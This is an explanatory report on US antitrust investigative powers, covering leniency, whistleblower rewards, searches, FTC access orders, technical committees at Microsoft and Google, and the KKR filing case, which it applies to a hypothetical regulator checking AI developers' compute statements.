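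### Moving evidence between civil and criminal investigations

The Justice Department can give a grand jury what it learns from a CID. Using grand jury evidence in a civil case is harder, because grand jury proceedings are secret. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Justice Department lawyers who did not take part in a grand jury investigation cannot use its material in a civil case unless a court finds a "particularized need" for it. In 1987, the Court allowed lawyers who had run the criminal investigation to keep using the material in a civil case without a court order.

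The distinction is awkward, but if civil lawyers could freely read grand jury files, the department would be tempted to open criminal investigations just to get evidence for civil suits. The lawyers who ran the criminal case already know what is in the files, so making them ask a court's permission to look again would protect very little.

Staff at a separate AI regulator would not have taken part in the grand jury investigation. If the regulator referred a developer's suspicious compute statement to prosecutors, and they investigated for a year and then brought no charges, the regulator could not count on seeing what they had found. It would need to send its own civil demand for the developer's records, preferably before the referral.

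### Leniency

Companies in a cartel have good reason to keep quiet, and usually only they know what they agreed to. The Antitrust Division uses its leniency policy to try to turn them against one another. A company that qualifies avoids criminal charges for the conspiracy it reports but must help the Division prosecute the others.

The terms of leniency depend on when the company confesses. "Type A" leniency is available only before the Division has begun an investigation, and only if the Division has not heard about the conspiracy from anyone else. The company's current directors, officers and employees also escape charges if they cooperate. "Type B" leniency is still possible after an investigation begins, as long as the company is the first to qualify and the Division does not yet have evidence likely to convict it. Under Type B, the Division decides whether to protect the employees. The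 difference is serious for executives because the Department of Justice typically seeks prison terms for individuals and regards them as the best deterrent.

Either way, the company must report promptly once it discovers the conduct, admit wrongdoing as a company, cooperate fully, do its best to compensate the victims and improve its compliance program. It must not have forced others to join and must clearly not have been the leader or originator. An individual can apply separately before an investigation begins.

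A company's lawyer can secure its place in line for leniency with a short report. If three manufacturers have been fixing prices and one calls the Division on Monday, it can get a "marker" by identifying itself, naming the product and describing the general nature of what it has found. A second manufacturer that calls on Tuesday can't get a marker while the first holds one. The first then has to supply enough detail to earn a conditional leniency letter. The final letter normally comes only after the Division has finished its investigation and any prosecutions, so the company has to keep cooperating for years.

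That cooperation can supply the probable cause for a search. An executive who attended the meetings can describe who else was there, and emails from the applicant's files may show which rivals kept notes. A search then puts pressure on the remaining companies, because they know that an investigation is under way, that agents may already have evidence against them, and that they have little time to make a Type B application. The department lists this "race for leniency" among the advantages of a search warrant.

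The policy has brought in a great deal of evidence over the past three decades, but it may now be attracting fewer companies. Parker Poe (2026), a law firm, writes that applications have "reportedly declined in recent years" but gives no number. A company that confesses still has to compensate its victims, and one that operates worldwide may have to confess to several governments at once, so some probably decide to stay silent.

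Leniency would suit compute verification less well than cartel cases. A price-fixing company risks a partner confessing first, but a developer can understate its compute alone. It would face that risk only if a cloud provider had helped to falsify the records. The developer's own engineers would be more promising informants.

### Whistleblower rewards

Until 2025 the Division could offer informants protection from prosecution but no money. That did little for innocent employees, who didn't need the protection and risked their careers by reporting. On July 8, 2025, the Division launched a rewards program with the US Postal Service, the law firm Weil reports. A person who voluntarily provides original information can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government collects, if the case brings in at least $1 million. A $100 million fine could therefore earn an informant $15 million to $30 million.

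The first award came about six months later. EBlock, which runs online auctions of used vehicles, had bought a company whose employees were rigging bids. According to the National Law Review, the conspirators developed software that placed fake bids in the names of real car dealers without their knowledge, in a scheme worth about $16 million. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Case Filings* show that EBlock learned of the conduct in January 2021 and tried to stop it, but that it continued until around February 2022. In January 2026 EBlock agreed to a fine of $3.28 million and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, which puts the charges on hold while the company keeps to certain terms. The informant received $1 million, or about 30% of the fine.

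Six months is very fast for a cartel case, so the Division may already have known something about EBlock when the program began. One award is also too few to tell whether the program brings in cases the Division would otherwise have missed.

The program is based on a postal statute, so it covers only crimes with some connection to the Postal Service. In EBlock's case, it was enough that documents related to the scheme had gone through the US mail (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Many cases would meet this requirement easily, but an informant might get no reward if the conspirators used only encrypted messages. A false statement about compute would have no obvious connection to the mail and is not an antitrust crime, so Congress would have to create a separate reward. That reward would have to be large enough to matter to highly paid engineers, and a share of a small fine would not be enough.

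Rewards should also make companies seek leniency sooner, because they now have to report before their own employees do, as well as before their rivals. A company cannot get Type A leniency once the Division has heard about the cartel from another source, including an employee. The company may not know that an employee has reported. If its lawyers find suspicious emails in March and investigate until June, and an employee calls the Division in April, every executive can lose the automatic protection that Type A offers. Rewards could also make managers more reluctant to ask employees what they know, in case the question prompts someone to claim the reward.

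### The auto parts searches of 2010

On the evening of February 23, 2010, FBI agents searched the offices of three Japanese car parts suppliers in the Detroit area: Denso, Yazaki and Tokai Rika. Associated Press' *FBI raids Toyota supplier Denso in antitrust probe* (2010) quotes a Justice Department spokeswoman as saying that the Antitrust Division was investigating possible cartel conduct and coordinating with the European Commission and other foreign authorities. Toyota was then in a crisis over vehicle recalls, but a Denso spokeswoman told reporters that the search was unrelated, according to IndustryWeek's *Three Toyota Suppliers Raided by FBI in Antitrust Case* (2010).

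At around the same time, officials in Japan searched Yazaki's main offices and two other makers of wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that carry power and signals around a car, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two more Japanese auto parts makers admit to price-fixing scheme*. Yazaki's European subsidiary also had a dawn raid, according to *Yazaki defends against antitrust investigations* (2013) by Jones Day, Yazaki's law firm. The evening start in Detroit was probably deliberate. Seven in the evening in Detroit is nine the next morning in Tokyo, and it still counts as daytime under Rule 41. If the FBI had waited until morning, Yazaki's Detroit office might have heard from Tokyo overnight.

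Although the Americans needed a judge's approval, they evidently still acted together with the other authorities. They must have had good information before anyone searched, and a leniency applicant may have provided it.

The investigation spread from one product to the next. About a year later, the FBI searched the Detroit office of a Takata subsidiary, according to Gardner Web's *Takata Office in Detroit Raided in Global Price-Fixing Probe*. By December 2011, the investigation involved at least 19 suppliers in six parts of the industry, with subpoenas and raids on at least four continents. Vellequette (2011) noted that as it grew, suppliers had powerful incentives to turn themselves in and report others. Searches probably added to those incentives, since a company that fears a search over one product has to ask its staff about all the others.

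Furukawa Electric was the first to settle with the Justice Department, for $200 million in November 2011. Japanese officials had searched its Tokyo offices, among others. On January 30, 2012, just over 23 months after the Detroit searches, the department announced that Yazaki would pay $470 million and Denso $78 million. Yazaki's fine was then the second-largest the department had obtained in a criminal antitrust case. *Japanese auto suppliers to pay price-fixing fine* (Pickler, 2012) reports that four Yazaki executives, all Japanese citizens, agreed to serve up to two years in US prisons. Investigators can seize evidence quickly in a search, but turning it into convictions can still take about as long as a hard-fought dispute over a civil demand.

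### Renesas and the use of searches in 2026

The semiconductor searches of early 2026 followed a similar pattern, though much less is public. Agents from the FBI and the Postal Service's inspector general searched the Santa Clara, California, premises of Renesas, a Japanese company that makes microcontrollers and other chips for cars, factories and connected devices. MLex, a news service that covers regulators, also reported warrants for certain employees and action elsewhere that day in the same investigation. The postal investigators' involvement might mean that the case began with a tip under the rewards program, but they also work with the Antitrust Division on other cases.

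MLex did not name its sources for the search. The Antitrust Division declined to comment, and the FBI would neither confirm nor deny that an investigation existed. A search does not establish guilt, and the affidavit explaining the suspicion normally stays sealed at this stage. Outsiders may have to wait for charges to learn what the judge saw, and may never learn it if the department closes the case.

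This secrecy makes it hard to judge how often the Division uses warrants. The Procurement Collusion Strike Force, a Justice Department team that pursues bid rigging on government contracts, has opened nearly 200 investigations since 2019, according to the National Law Review. It opened 100 of them in fiscal 2025, and its work has led to more than 85 guilty pleas and convictions. These figures do not include the number of searches, so they do not indicate whether agents entered a company's premises in most of the cases or only a few.

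Prosecutors can also get evidence from insiders without a search or a leniency deal. In 2026 a jury convicted Sioux Erosion Control, its part-owner and vice president, and an employee of fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up contracts for erosion control products (Smoak 2026, *Erosion Control Company and Employees Convicted in Criminal Antitrust Case*). Four other people, including a former Sioux employee, had already pleaded guilty when the department announced the charges. Conspirators who are too late for leniency may still get a lighter sentence if they cooperate, and a former colleague who attended the meetings can explain to a jury what a cryptic spreadsheet meant.

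## Access to company premises and systems by order or settlement

In civil cases, the antitrust agencies can sometimes examine a company's files and systems directly, but they must tell the company first. Agents can enter a company's offices without warning only in a criminal case, with a search warrant. The FTC can order a company under investigation to open its files. Once the Justice Department has won or settled a case, a court order can let officials inspect the company for years, and the court may also appoint outside experts to study its software.

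### FTC access orders

Section 9 of the FTC Act gives the FTC a right of access to company documents, which the Supreme Court read narrowly in *American Tobacco*. The right originally covered only corporations, but Congress extended it to individuals and partnerships in 1975. It still applies only to those the FTC is investigating or has brought a case against, whereas a subpoena can go to anyone with relevant documents. The FTC could therefore use this right to make an AI developer under investigation open its files, but not the developer's cloud provider, unless it was investigating the provider too.

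The FTC uses this power by issuing access orders. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, an order covers a company's files, "including electronic media". FTC staff can read the files and decide what to copy, instead of waiting for the company to send what it considers relevant.

A separate rule lets the FTC inspect, copy, test or sample the documents, storage media and objects it demands. Suppose a developer declares a 90-day training run. Staff could compare the training logs for six randomly chosen days with the data center's electricity records. If the developer had falsified the logs for 30 of the 90 days, staff would have about a 92% chance of picking at least one false day, though they would still have to recognize it as false.

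The FTC cannot use access orders in consumer protection investigations, because Congress repealed that authority. The rule on testing and sampling still applies to them. If the FTC suspected a developer of deceiving customers about a model, it could use a civil investigative demand (CID) to require the developer to hand over a storage drive, and then test it.

Access orders are harder to issue than subpoenas. The Federal Trade Commission's *Operating Manual*, a staff guide archived in 2009, says that only the Commission itself can issue an access order, whereas a single commissioner can sign a subpoena or CID. As with a CID, the company can negotiate and petition to quash, so it may have weeks to prepare before investigators see any files.

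If the company still refuses, FTC staff cannot force their way in. Section 9 lets the agency go directly to a district court to enforce a subpoena. For the agency's other orders, it describes a procedure in which the FTC asks the Attorney General to apply for a writ of mandamus, a court order commanding the company to obey.

Companies may care as much about where the FTC reads their records as about whether it reads them. After the FTC subpoenaed five companies in Philadelphia, their lawyer told the court that investigators could visit the companies' place of business at any time, but could not keep the records or take them to Washington. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Standard American, Inc* (Wood, 1961), the judge acknowledged that the statute did not expressly let the FTC take custody of documents, but allowed it to remove originals or copies for up to 30 days, because it needed a reasonable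 way to examine them and the companies did not seem to need them for daily business. An AI developer might also prefer an inspection on its own premises, because a copy of its training code on a government server would be an attractive target for thieves.

Access orders appear to be rare. The FTC does not seem to publish a count, and its manual covers them in one paragraph, compared with nearly three pages for special report orders. The only court case the manual cites on them dates from 1975. Staff probably seldom use them because a subpoena or CID can obtain most of the same evidence with less trouble. An access order would be worth the extra effort mainly when files are too large to send or too sensitive to leave the building, as training logs and code often are.

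### Inspection rights in consent decrees

Justice Department consent decrees commonly let the department check that a company is obeying the settlement. Microsoft accepted an inspection clause when it settled a monopolization case over Windows in 2002. The December 2025 judgment in the department's search monopoly case against Google has a similar clause, although Google lost that case rather than settling. After a written request and reasonable notice, Google must allow officials "to have access during Google's office hours to inspect and copy" its records. Officials can also interview employees, who may bring their own lawyers, and require written reports, including sworn ones. Microsoft's clause also explicitly covered source code.

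Officials can use an inspection clause without suspecting a violation, but they can ask only about matters the judgment covers. The clause is also easier to enforce than a CID, because a company that ignores it is already disobeying a court order and can be punished by the judge.

Agencies can use an inspection clause to obtain documents without visiting the company. In the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), the department and the states that sued alongside it report using their clause to obtain a copy of a recent contract between Google and another company.

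Before the judge signed the judgment, Google (2025) objected that a right to unlimited compliance reports, interviews and document requests was unreasonable. The concern is understandable, because the clause does not cap the number of requests. But Google can take a dispute to the judge, and with a cap, Google would have known when to expect no more requests.

### The Microsoft and Google technical committees

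Lawyers with the right to inspect source code may not understand what they find. The Microsoft decree therefore created a technical committee, a small group of outside experts who helped the plaintiffs enforce the decree. The Google search judgment created a larger committee.

| | Microsoft | Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three experts in software design and programming | Five experts in fields including software, AI, economics and data security |
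| Who selects them | The plaintiffs chose one and Microsoft one, and those two chose the third | The Justice Department, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google choose one each, and a majority of those three chooses the other two |
| Who appoints them | The court | The court |
| Who pays | Microsoft | Google |
| Access to code | Source code | Source code and algorithms |
| Access to premises | Any Microsoft facility, plus a permanent office on its main campus | Reasonable access to Google's facilities |
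| Regular reports to the plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six months |
| Use of its findings in court | Not admissible in enforcement proceedings | Admissible in proceedings to enforce the judgment |

After giving reasonable notice, both committees could interview employees, copy documents and use any system that employees could use. The notice requirement probably mattered less at Microsoft, because the experts had an office on the company's campus in Redmond, Washington. KGI's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), a report from a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, attributes much of the Microsoft committee's success to its on-site presence, its interviews with staff, its access to source code and its power to test products. Contributors to the report include employees of DuckDuckGo, a rival search company that would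 benefit from strict oversight of Google, but their advice about access is plausible.

Google pays its committee but has little control over the budget. If Google disputes a bill, it must put the money in escrow and prove that the expense is unreasonable. Failing to pay promptly violates the judgment. According to the Tech Policy Press commentary *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Google reportedly pressed for lower pay and part-time roles for the members. The committee submitted its first invoices on April 8, 2026, and confirmed on April 28 that it had received the money.

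Neither committee may make public statements about its work, and members can share what they learn only with the plaintiffs, the company and the court. They must tell the plaintiffs immediately if they have reason to believe the company has broken the terms. In Microsoft's case, the plaintiffs would then have had to prove the violation with other evidence. Google's committee is more useful to the plaintiffs in this respect, but Google's engineers may be less frank with it because their answers could appear in a report that the judge reads.

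Google's competitors also have to decide how much to tell the committee. Google asked to see any outside information the committee considered in making a recommendation. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), Judge Amit Mehta limited Google to material information the committee had relied on, because wider access might deter other companies from speaking openly. A cloud provider reporting a large customer's chip use to a compute regulator would have the same concern.

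The experts who understand Google's systems best may have worked for Google or its competitors, or may hope to. Members of the technical committee cannot have worked for Google or its competitors in the six months before joining, or work for them in the year after leaving, without the court's permission. In August 2026 the Department of Justice and Google asked the judge to clarify the restriction on later employment. Their *Joint Status Report* (2026) proposes a list of 11 companies that would count as competitors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek. A regulator that needed engineers to check training logs would have trouble hiring them on similar terms, because these companies are among the engineers' most likely future employers.

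### The errors in Microsoft's documentation

Windows computers exchange information with servers using rules called communications protocols. The decree required Microsoft to make these protocols available to other companies, so that servers running rival software could work properly with Windows. Microsoft therefore had to write documentation that an outside programmer could follow, and the committee checked whether it was complete and accurate.

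The work took much longer than planned. The decree was supposed to last five years from November 2002. At one stage, the plaintiffs were unhappy with how slowly Microsoft improved its documents in response to the committee's findings, and the two sides agreed on new deadlines, including 60 days to fix problems that blocked the committee's projects. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia extended the decree more than once, including through its *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009), and the decree expired in May 2011.

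The Department of Justice and Microsoft's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011) describes the last months. At the end of 2010, 6,018 problems the committee had identified in the documentation were open, many times the previous peak. The committee had agreed to stop submitting new ones on January 1, so it may have rushed to report as many as it could. But most do not seem to have been trivial. At the end of February, 2,639 of the committee's problems were still open, and 97% of those were in the top two of three priority classes.

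By late April, the committee and Microsoft had resolved nearly all the problems, and the committee had taken over revising one set of documents. The plaintiffs concluded that the documentation was good enough for other companies to use and that the decree could expire.

More than 400 Microsoft employees and contractors were then working on the documentation, although much of their work also served similar programs, including one in Europe. A raid could not have produced this result, because the experts had to test the documents, report errors and check each correction. But the process took eight and a half years and a large staff at a single company. A regulator supervising several AI developers this closely would need far more experts than the three on Microsoft's committee.

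### The Google committee's first months

The committee overseeing Google has barely started work. Mehta expected setup to take one year of the six-year judgment. He signed the judgment on December 5, 2025, and appointed the first three members on January 21, as MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) reports. Negotiations over their contracts, confidentiality and legal protection continued until March 30. The committee sent its first demand for documents on April 27, nearly five months after the judgment.

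Google gave the committee some documents within four days of its first demand but was slower with other requests. On April 2, the committee asked to interview a Google employee who knew about security standards. By May 4, according to the plaintiffs, Google had said it knew who the right person was but had not given a name. The two sides had also not signed the agreement on source code by then, and Google had sent its first draft only in mid-April.

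The committee has since gained its last two members, Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive (Courthouse News, *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*). Mehta has described the committee as an "instrument" for helping the Justice Department enforce the judgment, and Courthouse News reports that he is wary of refereeing small disputes. He will still hear serious objections from Google. In June he said Google deserved additional information about the committee (May, 2026, *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*).

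The judgment also requires Google to appoint an internal compliance officer. The plaintiffs interviewed and rejected Google's first candidate, then approved the head of enterprise risk management at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The officer distributes the judgment to directors, arranges annual training and handles complaints. A compliance officer knows the company much better than an outsider does, but still works for it.

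In a separate case about advertising technology, a federal court in Virginia ordered Google in September 2026 to make its products work more closely with those of its rivals (Department of Justice, 2026). Google must also appoint an antitrust monitor, according to *Google's ad tech monopoly will remain, but must relax rules* (Hale, 2026). If Google can choose the monitor without the plaintiffs' or the court's approval, it will have more influence over the monitor than over the committee in the search case, where it selects only one of the five members.

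### Losing surprise and gaining time

Access orders, inspection clauses and technical committees all give the company notice, which a dishonest company can use to delete or alter its records. The company also knows about the lawsuit long before anyone gains a right to inspect its premises or systems. The government sued Microsoft in 1998 and Google in 2020, and each had more than four years to prepare, in which time a developer could train several generations of AI models.

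Long-term access makes up for some of this, because a committee can see how records change, while investigators in a raid copy them as they stand on one day. Suppose a committee copies an AI developer's job logs in March, and in June the developer relabels a third of a training run as a failed experiment. The committee could compare the new logs with its March copy and ask who changed them. It could also ask the engineers how the cluster normally works, which would make an implausible log easier to spot.

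This would work only for runs still in progress when the committee arrived or started afterward, and only on systems the committee knew about. An expert with an office at a developer's headquarters might not hear about a cluster the developer had rented elsewhere through another company.

A company that agrees to a settlement may still be slow to cooperate. Microsoft agreed to its decree but took more than eight years to produce adequate documents. Google is appealing a judgment it never agreed to, so it may have less reason to help the committee start work quickly. A compute regulator could avoid part of this delay by setting the experts' contracts, confidentiality terms and rules on access to code before it needed to inspect anyone.

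Microsoft's committee also had an advantage that a compute regulator would lack, because other companies had to use the instructions it was checking, and some of them reported errors. A program built from incorrect instructions might fail. Understating training compute wouldn't cause anyone's software to fail, so the regulator's experts would have to find the error in the developer's records.

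## Keeping the evidence confidential and checking that it is complete

Experts can find errors only in the records they receive, so an agency has to check that a company has handed over everything it should. The agency must also keep what it receives confidential. Companies give investigators pricing plans, source code and merger strategies that competitors could use, and they would resist much harder if such material often leaked.

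### Who may see the files

The U.S. Code's *Custodian of documents, answers and transcripts* requires the head of the Antitrust Division to name an investigator as custodian of everything the Justice Department obtains through CIDs. The custodian is responsible for how the department uses this material. Nobody outside the department may examine it without the consent of the company that produced it, with several exceptions. Department lawyers can use it in court, before a grand jury or in another federal agency's proceedings. The FTC can have copies if it asks in writing and follows the same rules. Congress and its committees can also obtain it.

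The FTC's files and merger filings have their own rules.

| | Justice Department CID material | FTC investigation files | Merger filings and second requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian required by statute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Available through a public-records request | No | No | No |
| Available to Congress | Yes | Yes, but the FTC must tell the company | Yes |
| Available to state attorneys general | With the company's consent | Yes, if they agree to keep it confidential | With the company's consent |
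| Available to foreign antitrust agencies | With consent or under a special agreement | With consent or under a special agreement | With consent |
| Usable in a court case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company can ask for documents back | Yes, but not copies | Yes, but not copies | No statutory right |

A company can ask the Justice Department to return its original documents once a case is over, or if the department brings no case within a reasonable time. This right mattered more in 1962, when companies delivered boxes of paper. Almost everything a company hands over now is a copy, which the department can keep.

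Under the U.S. Code, if the FTC's custodian neglects a duty, a company can ask a federal court to order the custodian to perform it. The FTC must also give a company ten days' notice before publishing anything the company has marked confidential, which is enough time to sue. Federal employees who leak trade secrets can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year.

Secrecy can hinder other enforcers. In 1985 two federal appeals courts held that the FTC could not give merger filings to state attorneys general, even for the states' own antitrust investigations. States now usually ask the merging companies to waive confidentiality. Companies often agree, since a state without the filings may take longer to investigate. Washington and Colorado have passed laws that require some companies to send them the federal merger form directly.

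Sharing evidence with other countries is harder still. A 1994 act lets the US agencies exchange confidential antitrust evidence with a foreign authority if the two governments have signed an agreement. The act excludes merger filings, and only Australia has signed one of these agreements. A compute regulator would face this problem early if a developer trained models in several countries, because each government might hold records that the others could not see.

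### How confidential files have got out

In 2012, FTC staff used Google's confidential emails and data to write a long internal report on whether the company had abused its position in search. Three years later, the FTC accidentally sent every other page of the report to the Wall Street Journal in response to a public-records request. The FTC asked for the pages back, but the newspaper kept them and published a story. The statute already exempted the report from disclosure, so the fault lay in how the FTC handled it.

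Confidential material can also leak once a case reaches court. In September 2023, unredacted Microsoft documents appeared on a court website during the FTC's challenge to the company's purchase of Activision, a video game maker. They included plans for an unannounced Xbox console. The FTC said it had not uploaded them, and the judge's order indicated that Microsoft had supplied the files.

These leaks were embarrassing, but a competitor could not have used the slides to build an Xbox, whereas a rival might be able to use leaked training code the same day. A compute regulator would therefore have good reason to copy as little as possible, and often would not need the code if it only wanted to count operations.

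### Checking a company's own selection

Merger filings, like answers to CIDs, come with a certificate of completeness. An officer, director or general partner must declare, under penalty of perjury, that the filing was prepared under their supervision and is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. The certificate makes one person responsible and stops the company from later denying what it filed. It does much less to make that person check that nothing is missing, because an executive who signs without reading the documents may honestly not know of a gap.

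The agency can ask someone who runs the company's record systems to testify about what the company keeps, for how long, and who can delete it. This takes few resources, and the answers may reveal a database or messaging service that the company's lawyers never mentioned. It is better to ask early. If a witness explains in March that the system deletes logs after 90 days, the agency still has time to save the logs from January.

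If a company withholds documents because they contain legal advice, the agency can require a list giving each document's author, recipients and date, and the reason for withholding it. Investigators can use the list to challenge doubtful entries without seeing the documents' contents. For example, a pricing spreadsheet sent to 15 salespeople and copied to one lawyer is probably worth challenging.

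Customers and suppliers can help show how much is missing. Suppose a customer gives the agency 200 emails it exchanged with the company, and only 140 of them appear in the company's production. The company has left out 30% of the emails the agency can check. If the missing 60 all come from one salesman, investigators know whose files to ask about next. This only works for records that someone outside the company also has, and the most incriminating emails are often internal.

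For internal files, the agency can test how complete the company's search was. Suppose software sorts a million emails and rejects 900,000 as irrelevant. Reviewers read 1,500 of the rejected emails, chosen at random, and find that 15 of them, or 1%, were relevant. That suggests the software rejected about 9,000 relevant emails in total. If the company handed over 36,000 relevant emails, its search found about 80% of them. The Antitrust Division has asked companies that use such software to let it see a sample of the rejected documents.

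A random sample is good at revealing a poor search, but it can't reveal an email deleted before the search began. To prevent such deletions, the agency depends on the company's duty to preserve evidence. This duty generally begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation. Its lawyers then send employees a "legal hold", an instruction to stop deleting anything relevant. Before that point, a company can usually delete what it likes unless another law requires it to keep records.

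### Penalties for concealment and false statements

Anyone who destroys or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, under a law Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Concealing documents demanded by a Justice Department CID carries up to five years in prison. So does knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency, if the statement could influence what the agency does.

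Prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, and they rarely bring such cases over merger filings. One exception involved Hyosung, a South Korean company whose cash-machine business wanted to buy an American competitor. An executive altered documents before the company submitted them with its merger filing. He pleaded guilty and received a five-month prison sentence, and a Hyosung subsidiary paid a $200,000 fine.

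Civil penalties are easier to impose because the government does not have to prove intent to deceive or that the merger was illegal. They build up for each day a filing remains defective, but the amounts vary widely. In August 2025 Amedisys, a home health company, agreed to pay $1.1 million to settle a claim that it had falsely certified its answer to a second request. UnitedHealth was buying it for about $3.3 billion, so the penalty was around 0.03% of the price. A company expecting a penalty that small might reasonably conclude that a few months' delay would cost it more than the penalty.

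### KKR's merger filings

KKR is a private equity firm, so its main business is buying and selling companies. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Justice Department sued it over at least 16 deals from 2021 and 2022. The complaint, *United States of America v. KKR & Co. Inc* (2025), accuses KKR of leaving required documents out of its filings for ten deals and altering documents for eight, with four deals in both groups. It also accuses KKR of closing two deals without filing. KKR denied breaking the law, and no court tried the allegations.

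Most of the dispute concerned "Item 4" documents. Under this item, the merger form required companies to submit reports written for their officers or directors about how a deal might affect competition, market shares or sales growth. These reports are useful to investigators because executives write them to decide whether to spend money, usually before lawyers can edit the language.

The department became suspicious because one filing contained so few documents. In March 2022 KKR notified the agencies that it planned to buy TalentNeuron, which sells labor market data, for $300 million. KKR already owned TalentNeuron's most significant competitor, yet it submitted only two Item 4 documents. Antitrust Division staff opened a preliminary investigation and pointed out to KKR how few it had submitted. When KKR refiled in April, it added two more, including a report to its investment committee.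 According to the complaint, the committee had seen this report on the day of the first filing, immediately before one of its members certified that the filing was complete. A subpoena then turned up three more documents. KKR partly blamed its outside lawyers and eventually abandoned the deal.

The Division used further subpoenas, for documents and testimony, to examine KKR's other filings.

| Deal | Approximate price | Item 4 documents first submitted | Documents allegedly left out | Alleged alterations |
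|---|---|---|---|---|
| TalentNeuron | $300 million | 2 | At least 4 | None |
| Emsi | $350 million | 2 | 28 | A row about competitive behavior deleted from a chart |
| Lynx | $425 million | 5 | 29 | Five pages deleted from one document |

If these figures are right, the agencies saw two of the 30 documents about Emsi that they should have seen before KKR bought it. Emsi competed with another KKR company, Burning Glass, and the missing documents described the two as the only players in their market. After the deal closed, a consultant hired by KKR recommended raising prices by about 20% on average, partly because there was less competition. The department learned the details roughly two years later.

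Some alterations appear to have been deliberate. In another deal, KKR employees deleted 40 of the 48 pages in one document and 25 of the 42 in a second. A partner reviewing the Emsi report had circled the section on competitive behavior and noted that it needed revision "for HSR purposes". In emails about a different filing, one employee wrote that she had always been told "less is more", and a senior colleague agreed.

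The corrections were also unreliable. Several months after the investigation began, KKR made a filing for its purchase of OutSystems that left out some documents and included two altered ones. Three months later, it filed a correction that added the missing documents but still included the two altered ones. KKR admitted the alterations more than 15 months after the original filing. An agency that catches an omission should therefore check the corrected version at least as carefully as the original.

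KKR sued the government two days after the department sued it. Its *Complaint* (2025) called the errors trivial and said none had affected a merger review. It said that only two of the deals involved any overlap between competing businesses, and that KKR's filings had disclosed the overlap in both. KKR argued that the initial filing exists to alert the agencies to a deal, and that they can send a second request if they want more. It also complained about the rules, saying that the FTC itself had called the Item 4 requirement confusing. It said companies could black out irrelevant parts of board minutes but not of other documents, and could leave out instant messages but apparently not emails. KKR also argued that penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars for such errors would be unconstitutional.

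The argument about confusing rules is fairly strong for omissions, since careful lawyers could disagree about whether a particular draft had to be submitted. It is much weaker for alterations, because uncertainty about which reports to submit doesn't explain deleting 40 pages from one. Agencies also can't rely on a second request to correct a misleading first filing, because staff decide whether to send one partly based on the documents they already have.

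The two sides settled on August 26, 2026, with KKR agreeing to pay $250 million but admitting no wrongdoing. Wachtell Lipton, a law firm, describes the payment as more than 20 times the previous record for violating the HSR Act. The firm also notes that neither agency has claimed that any of the acquisitions broke antitrust law, although the department's complaint called two of them potentially anticompetitive.

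The department had sought at least $650 million, or roughly 12,600 days of violations at the maximum daily rate. It accepted less because KKR was willing to settle and had adopted a better compliance program, according to Bracewell (2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that a tentative settlement shortly before the 2024 election was also for about $250 million. The parties never completed it, and then litigated for 19 months before settling for about the same amount.

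The settlement also ended a criminal investigation in which prosecutors persuaded a judge to let them read KKR's communications with its lawyers, including Kirkland & Ellis, as Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Won Access to KKR's Emails With Lawyers* (2026) reports. Judges seldom allow this. The usual ground is that a client used the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud, but the ruling came in a confidential proceeding, so outsiders cannot tell what the judge thought of the evidence.

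KKR may not have paid the penalty yet, because a judge had apparently not entered the final judgment by early December. The court approved the preliminary agreement on August 28, according to Nixon Peabody's *Private-equity firm KKR to pay $250M for alleged HSR Act violations* (2026). Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation and Order* (2026), the public then had 60 days to comment before a judge could enter the final judgment. HedgeCo.Net's *KKR Agreed a Record $250 Million Civil Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) puts the official notice on September 4 and says that payment is due within 30 days of the judgment.

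KKR may not bear the penalty, which is only about 1% of the deals' combined value of $24.7 billion. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), KKR says that outside law firms will reimburse the whole amount, with no financial impact on KKR, and that it acted in good faith and in line with industry practice. Making law firms pay should encourage them to ask clients tougher questions, but the complaint describes KKR employees agreeing to withhold documents from their own outside lawyers, which people at KKR were best placed to prevent.

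Other companies have allegedly tried to avoid filing altogether. In early 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, a maker of heart valves, was negotiating to buy two competing developers of the same product. A merger filing for one of them, JC Medical, would have drawn attention to both. According to the FTC, Edwards therefore paid $115 million for JC Medical, just under the $119.5 million filing threshold, and made a separate $25 million investment that was partly payment for JC Medical. Edwards and the seller agreed to pay $12 million between them. The FTC relied on internal documents and testimony, because the price alone looked legal. A developer could split a training run into two pieces, each below a compute threshold, and a regulator would probably need the same kind of evidence to show that the pieces belonged together.

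### Deleted chats at Google

KKR's original documents survived, so the department could compare them with the altered ones. At Google, much of the evidence was gone.

Google's internal chat service, which employees use every day, deleted messages in many conversations after 24 hours unless an employee had switched on the history setting. Google kept this arrangement after companies, consumers and states sued it over its app store. It told employees under a legal hold to save relevant chats but left them to decide which chats were relevant.

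Judge James Donato (2023) explains in *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* that the plaintiffs learned during discovery that Google had not properly preserved its chats. He held a hearing with witnesses and had Google produce about 52,271 more chats, according to eDiscovery Today's *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation* (2023). Google had trained its employees to "communicate with care", and in some of the surviving messages, employees worried that a court might read them.

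According to Courthouse News, Donato said Google had been free to choose any retention period for its chats, but he thought its conduct "after the lawsuits were filed" fell far short. Reuters' *US court sanctions Google for deleting evidence in antitrust cases* (2023) reports his finding that Google destroyed the evidence intentionally. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs for the dispute, a trivial sum for Google.

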